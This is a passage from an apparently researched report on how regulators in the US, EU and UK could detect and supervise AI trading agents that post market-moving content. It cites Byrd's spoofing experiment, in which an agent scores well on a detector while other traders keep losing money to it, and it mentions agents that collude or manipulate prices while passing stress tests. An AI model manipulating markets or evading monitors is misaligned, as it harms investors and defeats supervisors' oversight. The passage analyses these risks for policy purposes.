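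Under a duty to test and supervise trading agents, a regulator would only have to show that the firm deployed the agent without adequate checks. It would not have to prove intent or that the agent's posts moved a price. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* explains that EU investment firms must already test trading algorithms before using them, monitor them in real time and keep records of their activity.

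How well a duty like this works depends on the tests it requires. A firm could check that its agent's orders are the right size without checking its posts. Byrd's spoofing experiment showed that an agent can score well on a detector while other traders keep losing money to the agent.

### Who holds the evidence

To compare an author's posts with its trades, a regulator has to combine records from exchanges and brokers, social media platforms, and the firm itself.

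| Record | Holder | Access in the US | Access in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and trades | Exchanges and brokers | A shared audit trail that the SEC can search | Reports to national authorities, and requests for order data |
| Public posts | Platforms, and anyone who saved a copy | Open to anyone until deleted | Open to anyone until deleted |
| Identity behind an account | Platforms | Subpoena | An order under EU or national law |
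| Private messages | Platforms and senders | A warrant in a criminal case, or a subpoena to the sender | Depends on national law |
| Models, logs and training records | The firm | Inspection of a registered firm, or a subpoena | A demand to the firm |

In the US, the consolidated audit trail follows orders for shares and listed options from the broker to the exchange. In 2025 the SEC exempted brokers from reporting individual customers' names and addresses to the trail. So even after a platform identifies the person who runs an account, an investigator may still have to ask brokers which customer code belongs to that person. The SEC cannot obtain a search warrant itself, so to get private messages it has in practice to ask the sender or rely on criminal prosecutors.

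When an investment firm decides on a trade, EU rules require its trade report to identify the person or algorithm responsible for the decision. An investigator could use this to separate the agent's trades from the rest of the firm's before comparing them with the agent's posts.

National authorities run the investigations in the EU, which is a weakness because an agent could operate from one country, trade on an exchange in a second and post on a platform based in a third. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime* identifies this cross-border fragmentation as a serious obstacle to detection. The proposals for a harm-based test would also give more power to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national authorities, and encourage private "bounty-hunters" to help enforce the rules. Bounty-hunters could collect posts and prices, but without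 trading records they could not check what a post's author held.

Combining records also exposes innocent people. A regulator that checked every account flagged by the public-data screen in the earlier example would identify and examine about eleven innocent account holders for every manipulator. A court or privacy authority might reasonably ask for better evidence before allowing this.

More computing power would help a regulator process data but not obtain it. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* describes how the regulator handles a billion rows of data a day and is exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets. Such agents could analyse more trading data, but they could not identify the owner of a social media account unless a platform supplied the name.

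The firm's own records may be the hardest to replace. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* notes that an order audit trail still shows what an agent ordered but no longer shows why. If the firm overwrites the agent's policy each time it learns, a later subpoena cannot recover the version that wrote a suspicious post.

### Where supervisors stood in 2026

US banking regulators replaced their main guidance on the risks of financial models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves out generative and agentic AI, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving", but covers other AI models. It would therefore probably cover the sentiment classifier in Byrd's reading agent, but it would not cover the language model that wrote the posts or, most likely, the agent that chose their tone.

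The exclusion has limited effect because the guidance is for banks, mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets, and is not enforceable even for the models it covers. In a footnote, the agencies tell banks to choose controls for excluded systems through their general risk management, so agentic AI is not exempt from supervision, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. The agencies also planned to ask for information on banks' use of agentic AI.

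ESMA included AI in a briefing on algorithmic trading for national supervisors. It describes the briefing as non-binding, but the briefing builds on requirements that do bind firms. According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, firms must test that their algorithms do not facilitate abusive practices, and test again after any change that may alter an algorithm's behaviour. They must also approve, timestamp and record such changes.

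This scheme is hard to apply to an agent that keeps learning, because every update may alter its behaviour. If it retrains each night, the firm would apparently have to test and approve it each morning. If it learns after every trade, the firm could comply only by freezing the policy between tests. That restriction would be useful because the version an auditor examined would be the version that traded. The briefing's stress test would reveal little about manipulation. It checks whether a system can handle twice its recent peak in messages or trades, and a manipulative agent that writes two posts a minute could pass easily.

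The Bank of England's position has changed the most. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports an earlier warning by Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, that heads of trading would be held responsible if AI trading agents caused harm. That approach relies on existing accountability. But in *Agents of change* (30 June 2026), Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, said that its frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that human approval of every action was unlikely to be realistic. Reuters' *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* (2026) called this a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were enough.

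In trading, Breeden worried mainly that many agents might react to the same trigger and amplify a market shock. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to study herding in simulations. Breeden also raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch and of adding public policy objectives to agents' goals. A kill switch might limit a crash set off by a false headline, but a scheme that earns $20 per round trip would not trigger it.

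The Bank returned to the subject in November. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported Hall's warning that trading agents could collude and threaten liquidity. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the committee had examined what happens when several agents respond to similar information. A posting agent would exploit that situation, although the Bank is concerned with market stability, not with whether someone wrote the information to mislead.

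### Are new rules necessary?

Much of the case against new rules comes from the example of the trading firm. The SEC can bring a negligence claim, EU law already covers opinions from those with undisclosed positions, and EU firms must test their algorithms for abusive behaviour. Breeden said that trading firms, for now, mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Rules written for today's agents might soon be out of date, and a broad ban on automated posts that move prices would also cover honest research.

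These duties protect the market much less when the operator is not a regulated firm. A Robinhood customer who connects an outside AI agent and lets it trade and post has no general duty to test it or keep its logs. Fraud law still applies, but it is harder to say what a hobbyist should have known about a program someone else built. Responsibility could fall on the customer, the developer or the broker, and each could plausibly argue that another was better placed to notice the manipulation.

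A narrow record-keeping rule would address this gap without settling the argument about intent. It could require anyone who offers an agent that can both trade and publish to keep the agent's posts, its positions and each version of its policy. The rule would not make honest opinions unlawful, and it would preserve the evidence that both negligence and fraud cases need. Developers would need some extra storage, and the rule would do nothing about operators who build their own agents and ignore it.
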